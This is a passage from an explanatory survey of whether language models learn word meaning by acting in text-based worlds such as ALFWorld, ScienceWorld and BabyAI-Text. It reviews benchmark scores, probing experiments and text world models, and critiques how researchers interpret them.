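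The last row shows how much BUTLER depended on familiar phrasing. The text world expresses goals with 12 templates, two for each type of task, such as "put a clean {object} in {place}". People's versions of the same goals contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates did not, including "chill", "wash" and "rag". Even with word vectors from BERT to help, BUTLER succeeded less than half as often on these versions as on the templated ones. RTFM has the same weakness, with 12 templates for goals and 10 for each of two kinds of rule. An agent can learn where the important word comes in a few dozen sentence patterns without being able to read much else.

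Learning in text did have an advantage over learning from images when the rooms were new. Given perfect recognition and equal numbers of practice tasks, an agent trained only in text completed 34 per cent of tasks in new 3D rooms, compared with 23 per cent for one trained only in 3D. In familiar rooms, the text-trained agent completed 27 per cent and the 3D-trained agent 34 per cent. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the 3D-trained agent overfitted to the rooms it had practised in.

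They also found that the list of commands hindered learning. When they trained an agent to choose from TextWorld's list, it learned nothing about what objects are for and completed no tasks in 3D, where there was no list.

ALFWorld does not fully answer Harnad's complaint that a text world connects words only to other words, because BUTLER itself never received an image. A detector, trained separately on labelled pictures of 73 kinds of object, connected the word "mug" to the look of a mug. BUTLER contributed a plan that still worked once the detector had identified the objects.

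### From science questions to experiments

By 2022, the best language models could answer more than 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions in school science exams. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built *ScienceWorld*, a text world, to test whether models could use that knowledge. It has ten locations, up to 200 types of object and simple simulations of heat, electricity, chemistry and living things. Instead of just answering that ice melts on a stove, a model has to find some ice, put it in a container, take it to the stove and switch the stove on.

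The 30 tasks range from boiling water to breeding plants and have 7,200 variations. Wang and colleagues kept the variations with new substances, plants and animals out of training. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include credit for intermediate steps.

| Agent | How it learned | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Trial and error | 1.5 million | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | Trial and error | 5.5 million | 0.11 |
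| Two science-question models | Imitating an expert | 11 billion each | 0.08 each |
| CALM | Imitation, then trial and error | 131 million | 0.05 |

An agent that picks valid commands at random scored about 0.03 on average. On the task of finding a non-living thing, it scored 0.63, higher than any trained agent, presumably because almost everything in a house is non-living.

Wang and colleagues took DRRN's lead over models thousands of times larger as support for the idea that an agent has to learn in an interactive world. But the models differed in size, type of training and help with commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactive learning. DRRN had practised the tasks and received points for progress, while the two large models had only copied an expert's commands. CALM also practised and came last, but it lacked the list of valid actions that DRRN and the large models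 had.

ScienceWorld contains a better test of whether an agent uses what it knows. Several tasks come in pairs. In one version the agent has to find out whether a named object, such as a metal fork, conducts electricity, which a model might already know. In the other it must wire "unknown substance B" into a circuit to see if a bulb lights up. An agent that draws on its knowledge should do better with the fork. The two large models scored 0.05 each with named objects, and 0.04 and 0.05 with unknown ones. DRRN scored 0.07 with named objects and 0.20 with unknown ones. None of the three agents got far enough for their knowledge to matter, because they had trouble with steps such as finding the right room.

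### The same tests in 2026

Language models have since overtaken these early results. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 "mostly saturates" both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, leaving little room to improve. They had not trained it on either. Their ScienceWorld test covered 24 types of task, and the prompt for each environment included a completed example of the same type of task.

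Other figures for ALFWorld are much lower. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), GPT-5 completed 49.3 per cent of tasks, although it had the same limit of 30 commands as Sonnet 4.6. *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts differed as well as the models, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to ability.

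Small models trained on ALFWorld do better than either. Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, completed 13.0 per cent of tasks before training and 87.9 per cent after the training described in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*. A version that Wu and colleagues trained to use a memory of past attempts reached 85.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B is unlikely to understand English better than GPT-5, so its gains probably came from learning how ALFWorld works, including which commands the game accepts and how to search a room efficiently.

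The trained model also did slightly better on the part of the test meant to be unlike its training, 90.1 per cent against 86.7. After practising on thousands of tasks of the same six types, an agent apparently finds little that is new in another kitchen. The split did separate familiar from unfamiliar rooms in 2020, when BUTLER's scores fell in new ones, but it no longer does so for agents trained this way.

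Researchers still use ScienceWorld, but not always to test first attempts. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, gave agents 10 to 30 attempts at each of five tasks and averaged the last four scores. That average measures how well an agent learns from its own mistakes more than how well it does on its first attempt.

### Knowing where the eggs are

Much of an ALFWorld task is searching for objects. An agent that expects apples in the kitchen and cloths in the bathroom will finish sooner than one that opens every drawer, and Shridhar and colleagues wanted agents to learn such expectations. But the success rate doesn't distinguish knowing where people keep eggs from knowing what will happen to an egg in a microwave.

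Kumar and colleagues describe a task in which Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the bin. The egg was already in the bin, but Sonnet reasonably expected it to be elsewhere and searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners until it ran out of commands. In another attempt, Sonnet could query a separate program for the places where the game might have put an egg. It tried the more sensible places first, then looked in the bin and completed the task.

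They also changed where objects start in ALFWorld. Normally, an object is equally likely to start in any place the game allows. In the changed version, the probability of the *k*th place on a list was proportional to 1/*k*^1.25. With five possible places, the object would be in the first half the time and in the last about 7 per cent of the time. The tasks, wording and possible places stayed the same. Agents did worse without help, but they recovered most of the loss when they could ask how likely each place was.

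ScienceWorld's unknown substances guard better against this kind of prior knowledge. However much an agent knows about kitchens and forks, it has to build the circuit and look at the bulb to find out whether unknown substance B conducts electricity.

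## Whether acting in a world teaches words

Since 2023, several groups have trained language models on the consequences of commands, partly in the hope of grounding the models' words. Scores nearly always rise. For example, a small language model that practises thousands of ALFWorld tasks gets much better at ALFWorld. It is less clear whether the model learns anything about words, because a higher score can come from a better grasp of a word or from a habit that works only in the world where the model practised.

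### Meaning and habit

In Infocom's *Enchanter*, the spell "frotz" makes an object give off light. Suppose an agent learns to type "frotz book" whenever it enters a certain dark tunnel. It may have learned what "frotz" does, or only that typing this command after this screen raises its score. Its score in the tunnel is the same either way, so a test has to change something about the situation to show which of these it learned.

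An experimenter can change the game's wording without changing its world. An agent that knows "frotz" makes light should still cast it when the screen says "gloomy" instead of "dark", while an agent that only learned to respond to the old text may fail. The experimenter can also use the word in another game, or ask what the spell would do to a coin. A more laborious check is to train a second agent on the same screens and commands but mix up the consequences, so that "frotz" produces the effects of other spells. If both agents handle the word equally well, neither learned it from the consequences.

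Pretrained models already know most English words, so we can tell what acting taught them only by testing them before and after. An agent that fails may still know the word but be confused by an unfamiliar screen.

### Finding the green ball

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) tried to give a language model functional grounding through trial and error. In their text world, BabyAI-Text, the agent moves around a room of eight by eight squares containing keys, balls and boxes in six colours. The program describes what is ahead in fixed phrases, such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". The goal might be to go to the green ball, put one object next to another, or unlock a door with the key of the same colour. Eight other objects are there as distractions.

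The agent has six commands: "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", which opens doors. Most text games let a player reach anything in the room with one command, but here the agent has to turn and walk to it. The reward is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (turns used / turns allowed) for success, so finishing in 20 turns out of 100 earns 0.82.

The agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters that had already trained on written instructions. On each turn, its prompt contained the six commands, the goal, the last three observations and its last two commands. Carta and colleagues did not have it write a reply. They calculated how likely it was to write each command, by multiplying the probabilities of the command's words:

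P(command | prompt) = P(first word | prompt) × P(second word | prompt and first word) × …

They then divided each result by the total for all six commands. Suppose the model gives "go" a probability of 0.03, and "forward" a probability of 0.8 when it follows "go". The product for "go forward" is 0.024. If "turn left" has 0.010, "turn right" 0.005 and the other three commands 0.001 together, the total is 0.040, and the agent goes forward with a probability of 0.024/0.040, or 60 per cent. What the model learned about these words from text therefore affects the agent's choices from the first move.

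Carta and colleagues trained the model by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. A small added network estimated how much reward to expect from the current situation. After every 1,280 turns, training made commands more likely if they had led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they had led to less. Within each update, PPO stops pushing a command's probability further once it has changed by 20 per cent, which limits the effect of a few lucky games. Training adjusted the whole language model, so practice could in principle change how it represented words.

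Flan-T5 succeeded 80 per cent of the time after 250,000 turns and 90 per cent after about 600,000. DRRN was still below 20 per cent after 1.5 million turns, and so was a network much like Flan-T5 that had kept only the word vectors from pretraining. Adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" slowed the others but not Flan-T5. These results are good evidence that knowing a language helps an agent learn to act.

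The 90 per cent also overstates the agent's ability, because easy tasks finish sooner and so count more often in the average. The agent mastered going to objects and picking them up, but never found a reliable way to open locked doors.

### New words for things and for actions

Carta and colleagues then changed the vocabulary and tested again without further training. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over two training runs. The last three rows cover only the "go to" task, which is easier to complete by luck.

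| Change | Example | Random play | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15 | 11 | 89 |
| Other English nouns | "key" becomes "chair" | 15 | 9 | 87 |
| Invented nouns and colours | "red key" becomes "faze dax" | 15 | 11 | 88 |
| Synonyms for commands | "go forward" becomes "move ahead" | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| None ("go to" only) | | 30 | 27 | 81 |
| Commands in French | "go forward" becomes "aller tout droit" | 30 | 26 | 15 |
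| Everything in French | | 30 | 3 | 2 |

New nouns made almost no difference. (Their text mentions a 13 per cent drop for invented words, which does not match the 88 in their table, but the score would be high either way.) Carta and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent had grounded the words for directions and distances. But the agent could find a "faze dax" by matching names, as agents could in the cooking games. Phrases like "2 steps left" were the same as in training, so the test could not show whether the agent understood them or had only learned which command tends to follow them.

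The synonyms are more revealing because they replace the words for actions, which practice was supposed to ground. With synonyms, the trained model scored 12 per cent, the untrained one 2 and random play 15. Carta and colleagues conclude from the first two scores that grounding a word also helps with its synonyms, but the trained agent did no better than one that ignored the text, and its margin of error was 12 points. The researchers had also kept only the synonyms that the original model, Flan-T5, accepted as having the same meaning. The model therefore recognised "go forward" and "move ahead" as synonymous before training, but after 1.5 million turns of practice with one it could not use the other.

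Translating the commands into French gave an even clearer sign of habit. With the rest of the text still in English, the model's success rate fell from 26 per cent before training on the English commands to 15 per cent after it.

The words "then" and "after" provide another test. "Pick up the blue ball then go to the red box" and "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball" describe the same actions in the same order. Training raised success from 12 to 22 per cent on tasks with "then", but only from 13 to 17 per cent on tasks with "after", which is within the margin of error. In one example with "after", the trained model came to favour turning towards the box, which the sentence mentions first. A habit of heading for the first object named would produce this pattern, but the scores are too low to be sure.

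Carta and colleagues also trained the model in a world where "turn left" turned it right and "turn right" turned it left. It did worse at the very beginning, but then learned about as fast as with the usual meanings. They see this as a sign that their method can handle specialist vocabulary. By the standard of functional grounding, the model had learned the reversed commands correctly, so success in the game is weak evidence that it understands "left" correctly anywhere else. They left the effect of such training on a model's other abilities to later work.

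In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), an overlapping group, Aissi, Romac and colleagues, examined part of that question by presenting the same information in four formats: sections separated by line breaks, the same sections in another order, sections marked by tags like those in a web page's code, and ordinary prose. After training on the first format, two sizes of Flan-T5 completed more than 90 per cent of a set of household tasks, up from at most 45 per cent, but their success rates fell markedly in the other three.

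Part of that drop may come from trouble finding the goal in an unfamiliar layout, which has little to do with what words mean. But a reader who understood the sentences would have little trouble if the goal came before the list of commands. Aissi and colleagues also tested the models outside the game, with questions such as which of several objects suits a task. They concluded that ordinary training made only "superficial updates" and did not add to the models' knowledge of the environment.

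An extra training signal worked better. It rewarded the model for representing the same situation similarly in all four formats, and differently from other situations. This made the agents more robust to rewording and improved their answers to the questions. Acting may therefore teach more when the wording varies enough during practice that habits tied to one text stop working.

### What the consequences add

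An agent can also learn a task by copying an expert, without seeing what happens when it makes a mistake. Carta and colleagues compared the two methods on the "go to" task, giving each agent 400,000 turns of data.

| How the agent learned | Usual words | Invented nouns and colours |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 82% | 74% |
| Copying a program that never fails | 73% | 63% |
| Copying the trial-and-error agent | 69% | 70% |

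Trial and error gave better results than copying perfect play, probably because the copying agent had no experience of recovering from a wrong turn. The comparison is weaker as evidence about words. Invented names lowered the first agent's score by 8 points and the second's by 10, but did not lower the third's. The difference between the first two drops is well within the margin of error.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) combines copying expert play with a limited kind of exploration. At each step of a recorded expert game, the model proposes other commands, tries them in the environment and records the text that comes back. If the expert opens a fridge to get an egg, for example, the model might try to take the egg straight away and fail because the fridge is closed. It receives no points for these attempts, so it has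 to learn from the text.

They tested two ways of using these results. In *implicit world modelling*, the model first learns to predict the next observation from the current one and a command, and then learns to copy the expert. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the result of the expert's command with the results of its own and explains in writing why the expert's command was better. It then trains on both the explanation and the expert's command.

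The next table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed, first in the standard test and then in the test with unfamiliar rooms.

| Model | No training | Copying only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 / 5.5 | 78.1 / 74.2 | 83.6 / 77.3 | 85.9 / 77.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.8 / 4.7 | 78.1 / 64.1 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 82.0 / 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 / 18.8 | 80.5 / 63.3 | 85.9 / 78.1 | 85.2 / 72.7 |

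Most of the improvement came from copying expert recordings, which added 55.5 points for the largest model in the standard test. World modelling, which teaches the consequences of actions, added another 5.4. It helped more in unfamiliar rooms, adding 14.8 points for the same model. With either method, the model needed only half the expert recordings to match copying from all of them.

Two further comparisons help show where the gain came from. When the largest model explained the expert's commands without seeing any alternatives or their results, training on its explanations lowered its score in the standard test from 80.5 to 74.2. Its general knowledge of objects such as fridges and eggs was evidently a poor substitute for seeing the results. But when Zhang and colleagues trained it to prefer the expert's commands to its own, still without the results, the score rose to 82.8. Some of the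 benefit may therefore come from learning which commands to avoid, although this training was unstable and 82.8 was the score at its best point.

Seeing consequences clearly taught these models something about ALFWorld, but there is much less evidence that it taught them words. Even in the unfamiliar rooms, a model could do well with habits specific to ALFWorld. Learning that an egg is out of reach while the fridge is closed would be useful in a real kitchen, but learning how the game words its error messages would not. To tell these two kinds of learning apart, researchers could reword the commands or ask the model about fridges outside the game, as Aissi and colleagues did with their household tasks.

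*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model's internal settings unchanged and stores what it learns as rules in plain English. A separate agent explores a text world in which water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed animals. The language model reads the results and writes the rules, which are added to its prompt and improve its predictions. A person can then read them and judge whether they would hold in another world. But the model writes the rules with words it already knew, so they record what it found out about the game's plants and animals more than what it learned about language.

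### Verbs that name a result

Flan-T5, Llama and Qwen had all been trained on English text before they acted. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies how consequences teach a word from the beginning, using a network that had been trained on images but not on words. Its worlds are visual, so the results apply to text games only by analogy. The learner also only observes the changes caused by other people's actions, or by simulated ones, and doesn't act itself.

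Each example has a picture from before an action, a sentence about the action, and a picture from after it. In the basic task, the learner sees both pictures and predicts the sentence. Yao and colleagues gave DRRN a similar task, guessing which command came between two observations. Ma and colleagues added two tasks they call simulation. In forward simulation, the learner predicts the second picture from the first picture and the sentence. In backward simulation, it predicts the first picture from the second picture and the sentence.

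They expected this to help most with *result verbs*, such as "open", "break" and "slice", which describe the state an action brings about. It should help less with *manner verbs*, such as "stir" and "lick", because they describe how someone acts, which is hard to see in two still pictures. Nouns should benefit less than verbs, because a single picture can show what a banana is.

Most of the comparisons use about 489,000 examples in which an image generator edited a photograph to show the result of an action. Ma and colleagues measured a word's *surprisal*, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the learner gave to the correct word, so a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits and 1/16 has 4. They also measured how many training steps the learner needed to make most of its eventual progress on a word. The table compares two learners, each trained for 10,000 steps. One trained only on the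 basic task, and the other used half its steps for simulation, split equally between the two directions.

| Words | Reduction in steps needed | Final surprisal, basic task only | Final surprisal, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result verbs | 28% | 8.84 | 8.21 |
| Manner verbs | 5% | 8.14 | 7.56 |

Across all verbs, simulation reduced the steps needed by about 26 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for nouns. The predicted pattern is clear in the speed of learning but nearly disappears in final surprisal, which improved by 0.63 bits for result verbs and 0.58 for manner verbs. The learner was still far from mastering these words. For result verbs, simulation raised the typical probability of the correct word from about 1 in 460 to 1 in 300.

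Simulation also helped on 351,000 examples from real videos, but there it did not appear to help verbs more than nouns. Result verbs improved by 0.28 bits and the nouns that appeared with them by 0.25, while manner verbs improved by 0.15 and their nouns by 0.17. So the evidence that simulation helps with verbs in particular comes mainly from learning speed on generated pictures.

Ma and colleagues checked whether the learner simply benefited from more practice with pictures by training some learners on mismatched actions and results. In the simulation tasks, they swapped sentences between examples that started from the same photograph, so "open the box" might go with a picture of someone lifting it. The basic task kept its correct sentences. In testing, they replaced the second picture with the result of a different action and measured how much the surprisal of the original word rose. It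 rose more for learners trained on correct pairs in every comparison, so they had learned something about the words from the link between an action and its result. The benefit was about as large for manner verbs as for result verbs.

Simulation also helped the learner with new combinations such as "slice banana", when it had met "slice" and "banana" only in other phrases. It lowered the surprisal of verbs in these combinations from 8.53 to 8.05 bits. This is better evidence of learned meaning than any ALFWorld result for trained language models, because the word carried over to a new use and the experiment included a control for the consequences.

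The meaning learned may not be quite the one the researchers intended. A learner that had practised only backward simulation alongside the basic task relied almost entirely on the second picture. Replacing that picture with an unrelated one raised the surprisal of familiar verbs by 5.04 bits, while replacing the first raised it by only 0.16. The learner seems to have linked "slice" to the sight of slices, mostly regardless of whether the banana was whole before. Ma and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures encouraged this by showing unusually clear results. Learners that practised forward simulation used both pictures.

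If the same reasoning holds for text games, they should teach "open" better than "push". Opening a trap door in Zork I changes the description of the room, but pushing the rug and moving it both uncover the same trap door. A player who learned English only from that game could not learn how "push" differs from "move".

Interaction can also speed up word learning when there is no world to act in. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) trained a small language model that sometimes had to continue a sentence from its first five words or word pieces. A trained teacher model continued the same sentence, and a third model scored both versions by how advanced the language seemed for the student's stage of training. The student needed about 1,500 steps to learn one set of common words by reading alone, and 1,600 when it also learned from its own attempts. It needed 1,400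 when it learned from the teacher's demonstrations, and 900 when it learned from both attempts and demonstrations. The student never saw what any word did to an object, so faster learning through interaction does not by itself show that a model learned words from the consequences of acting in a world.

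## Whether language models can predict what a command will do

An agent that understands "open the trap door" should know that the trap door will then be open, that the player can now get into the cellar, and that the lantern is still where it was. Researchers can test for this knowledge directly instead of inferring it from the game score. They can read it from a model's internal activity while the model processes a game's text, or they can describe a situation and a command to the model and ask what happens next.

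### Reading the state of a chest from inside a model

Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text has no access to the situations that the text describes. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested this by asking whether the language models BART and T5 kept track of changes that are not stated in the text. For example, if a chest contains only a key, the chest is empty after "You pick up the key".

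Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. The language model T5 gives each word in a transcript a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The researchers averaged the vectors at every mention of an object, such as the chest. They also ran a statement, such as "the chest is open", through T5 and averaged its vectors. The probe combined the two averages into scores for "true", "false" and "unknown", where "unknown" covers cases in which the player has not looked yet. It then predicted the label with the highest score.

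For each statement, the probe in effect multiplies the object's vector by a separate set of weights for each answer. Suppose each vector had two numbers, and the weights for "the chest is open" were (0.5, 1) for true, (−0.5, −1) for false and (0, 0.2) for unknown.

| | Chest's vector | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "open chest" | (1, −2) | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| After "open chest" | (1, 2) | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.4 |

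The probe outputs "false" before the command and "true" after it. It is too simple to compute the effects of a series of commands, so if its outputs are correct for new games, the language model must have done most of that computation.

The transcripts came from TextWorld, with 79 worlds for training and nine others for testing. The table shows the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects) for which the probe got every fact right, and the percentage of whole situations for which it did.

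| What the probe read | Objects | Whole situations |
|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and then trained on TextWorld transcripts | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, pretrained only | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| A network trained only on TextWorld transcripts | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| A network with random settings | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Nothing (assume that no object has changed) | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Most objects in a game stay as they are, so even the method in the last row gets 74 per cent of them right. The middle rows show that pretraining on general text contributed more than training on the game's own transcripts. Matching words can't explain the result, since only about half of the commands shared any words with the statements they affected. The information about an object was also not confined to mentions of that object, because T5's score for whole situations fell only from 53.8 to 50.4 when the probe had to read an object's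 state from mentions of a different one.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues edited the vectors in a second set of texts, Alchemy, which describes pouring, mixing and draining beakers of coloured liquid. They took two texts with the same opening, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second. They then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the other text. The combined vectors matched no real text, but they should have represented both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction fitted that situation 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unedited texts. So the vectors affected what the model wrote, at least in Alchemy. The researchers did not repeat the edit in TextWorld.

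BART and T5 are long out of date, so their scores don't indicate how well current models perform. The result that still holds is that a model can learn from text alone to keep and use an internal record of a described situation.

### One command, written out as data

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked a model to predict a game's next state directly. They adapted 31 small games about scientific and everyday ideas so that each could print its complete state as structured data. In one game, a player holding a dirty plate, a dirty mug and a dirty knife types "put dirty plate in mug". The game's rule for "put" has four conditions.

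| Condition | What the data contain |
|---|---|
| The target is a container | Mug: isContainer = True |
| The target is open | Mug: isOpen = True |
| The player has the object | Player contains: plate, mug, knife |
| The object can be moved | Plate: isMoveable = True |

All four hold, so the command works and the state changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Player contains | Plate, mug, knife | Mug, knife |
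| Mug contains | Nothing | Plate |
| Plate: isDirty | True | True |

A model has to change two lists and leave everything else the same, including the dirt on the plate. It also has to predict that the plate fits in a mug, because the rule doesn't depend on size. Predicting failure would be wrong in this game, although it would be right for most real plates. A correct prediction is therefore evidence of functional grounding in this particular game.

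In another example from the same game, the command "eat dishwasher with dirty plate" does nothing, but the state still changes because time passes. Wang and colleagues therefore separated the direct effect of a command from changes that happen on their own. If the player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the direct effect is that the sink is on, and the cup then fills with water on its own.

They tested the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions. The table gives its percentage accuracy when something changed and it had to write out the full new state.

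| What GPT-4 predicted | With the game's rules, written by a person | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the command | 77.1 | 70.8 |
| The world's own changes | 38.6 | 24.4 |
| Both together | 59.9 | 54.1 |

(The last row is higher than the one above it because many commands, such as taking an apple, set off no further change.)

Removing the rules lowered accuracy by about 6 points for the direct effects of commands and 14 for changes that happen on their own. GPT-4 could evidently predict much of what "open" or "put" does without them, but it was less likely to guess how many degrees a stove adds each turn. Its errors were concentrated in camera settings and in properties that need arithmetic, such as temperature. It predicted most simple yes-or-no properties well.

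Four of the researchers did the same task by hand and averaged 80 per cent, against 49 for GPT-4. The comparison disadvantaged GPT-4 because it used the five games in which the model had predicted direct effects worst, with examples chosen so that it would fail about half of them. Wang and colleagues pointed out that errors accumulate over successive turns. A model that predicts each turn with 59.9 per cent accuracy has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.599^10) of making ten correct predictions in a row.

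### Training on what happens next

Accuracy rose sharply once researchers trained models on the task. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then trained small language models on the transcripts to predict the environment's next message. Unlike in the 2024 task, the models write ordinary game text instead of structured data. In the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such a predictor a *text world model*.

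The table shows how often the prediction matched the real message exactly, in per cent.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on transcripts | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

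Requiring an exact match means that a prediction can count as an error even when the difference doesn't affect play. In one TextWorld game, the player examines a door and the real reply begins "it is what it is, a wooden door", but the trained model predicted that the door "looks well-built". The strict scoring probably also explains much of Claude's jump from 17.7 to 49.1 per cent. Three examples can show a model how the game phrases its replies, but Claude could surely already predict what opening a trunk does.

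The scores near 100 per cent call for caution for a different reason, which is that in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld the predictor received a description of the starting state, including things hidden from the player, such as a mug in a closed cabinet. To predict what the player would find on opening the cabinet, it only had to look up the contents and keep track of anything that had moved.

The model had no such description in TextWorld. In the game with the wooden door, it correctly predicted that opening a trunk would reveal an old key, but the player's instructions had already mentioned the key in the trunk. It also correctly predicted that the next room, a kitchen, would contain a refrigerator and a counter, although the instructions mentioned only a stove. It had presumably learned what TextWorld kitchens contain from the 2,500 games in its training data.

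### Drift over a whole game

Li and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate by letting agents play with a model's predictions in place of the game's text. They then replayed the same commands in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it plays the real game directly. With Qwen2.5-7B as the predictor, it averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. WebShop was harder because the predictor had to invent search results. When GPT-4o started from real results, its ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

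With an accuracy of 70.6 per cent per turn, only about 3 per cent of ten-turn games in TextWorld would be free of errors. The ratio of 0.92 suggests that most errors didn't matter because they were in wording or in details the agent didn't need.

But the ratio can hide failures. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect 1.00 in ALFWorld because it completed the same 7.7 per cent of tasks both ways. In TextWorld, it completed every task in the predicted world and 97 per cent in the real game, but only 69 per cent when its commands from the predicted world were replayed in the real one. The predictor had apparently accepted commands that would not have worked.

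Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from GPT-4o. A weaker agent makes moves that GPT-4o seldom made, so the predictor was trained on few examples of their results. In a smaller experiment in ScienceWorld, they replaced some of GPT-4o's transcripts with those of three other agents, and the ratio for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The predictor seems to have depended more on examples of similar play than a person would, since someone who understands a command can usually foresee its result even if the command is foolish.

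However, the model had learned more than particular houses, since the ratio in ALFWorld was 0.94 with new layouts and 0.96 with new types of room or unseen layouts. A model trained on several environments together was also more accurate than models trained separately on the same amount of data from each, especially in TextWorld and WebShop. But the rules of each world were the same in training and testing, so these results don't show whether a model knows what "open" means or only how these programs respond to it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the same idea outside games, to text such as terminal output.

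### Predictions when the rules are missing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, varied how much a model knew about the rules. They wrote six simulated worlds, including a leaking space station and a town just before an outbreak, and asked eight language models which facts would change and to what values. A program computed the correct answers.

The score, called F1, falls when a model misses changes or predicts false ones. It is twice the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of the number of predicted changes and the number of actual changes. If ten facts change and a model predicts eight changes, six of them correctly, it scores 12/18, or 0.67.

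In one test, models predicted what would happen over successive stretches of time without learning whether they had been right. In another, they controlled a character and saw the result of each action before making the next prediction. Each test had one version with detailed rules and one with only brief descriptions. The table gives F1 scores for five of the eight models.

| Model | No feedback, detailed rules | No feedback, descriptions | Feedback, detailed rules | Feedback, descriptions |
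|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the drop in the second column that models rely on the written rules and have not mastered how the worlds work. That seems too harsh as a judgment of understanding. Even a reader who understands every word can't calculate the remaining air from a description of a leak that omits its rate, and the researchers acknowledge that the version with descriptions alone partly measures guessing. When they scored only which rules would take effect and ignored the resulting values, the models reached between 0.28 and 0.50 in that version, so they often predicted the right kind of change but not its size.

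Models struggled to predict further ahead, even with detailed rules. Without feedback, their average score fell from 0.68 at the start of a simulation to 0.44 at the end. When they had to predict the state 48 time units ahead in one step, none scored above 0.23. The eight models tested included none from Anthropic, and several were small "Flash" versions, so stronger models may do better.

In a separate set of tasks, models had to run a world themselves by turning a story into changes of state. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. A model could move both people to the gate and open it, but leave out the handover of the card. The final state would look right even though the guard never received the card needed to open the gate. Models satisfied an average of 68 per cent of such causal requirements when they were given a ready-made world, and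 36 per cent when they had to build everything except the map.

### Predicting well and choosing badly

Prediction can help an agent choose. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. Li and colleagues let agents use the trained predictor to check whether a purchase would succeed, and buy only if it predicted success. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 36.7 per cent with up to 50 checks. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent with up to two checks, but only to 25.6 per cent with up to 50. The researchers suggest that repeated checks changed the agent's behaviour by changing the text it was working from.

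A prediction can also be mostly accurate and still lead to the wrong choice. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions missing the item the agent needed for its next action with predictions missing only irrelevant material. The first kind scored 0.96 on a standard measure of shared words and the second scored 0.80, because removing one important item changes so little of the text.

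They proposed a measure based on the agent's next decision. A second language model, which stays fixed, estimates how likely the next recorded command is after the real text and after the predicted text. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the command's words (or word pieces), the reward is

−|ℓ(predicted text) − ℓ(real text)|

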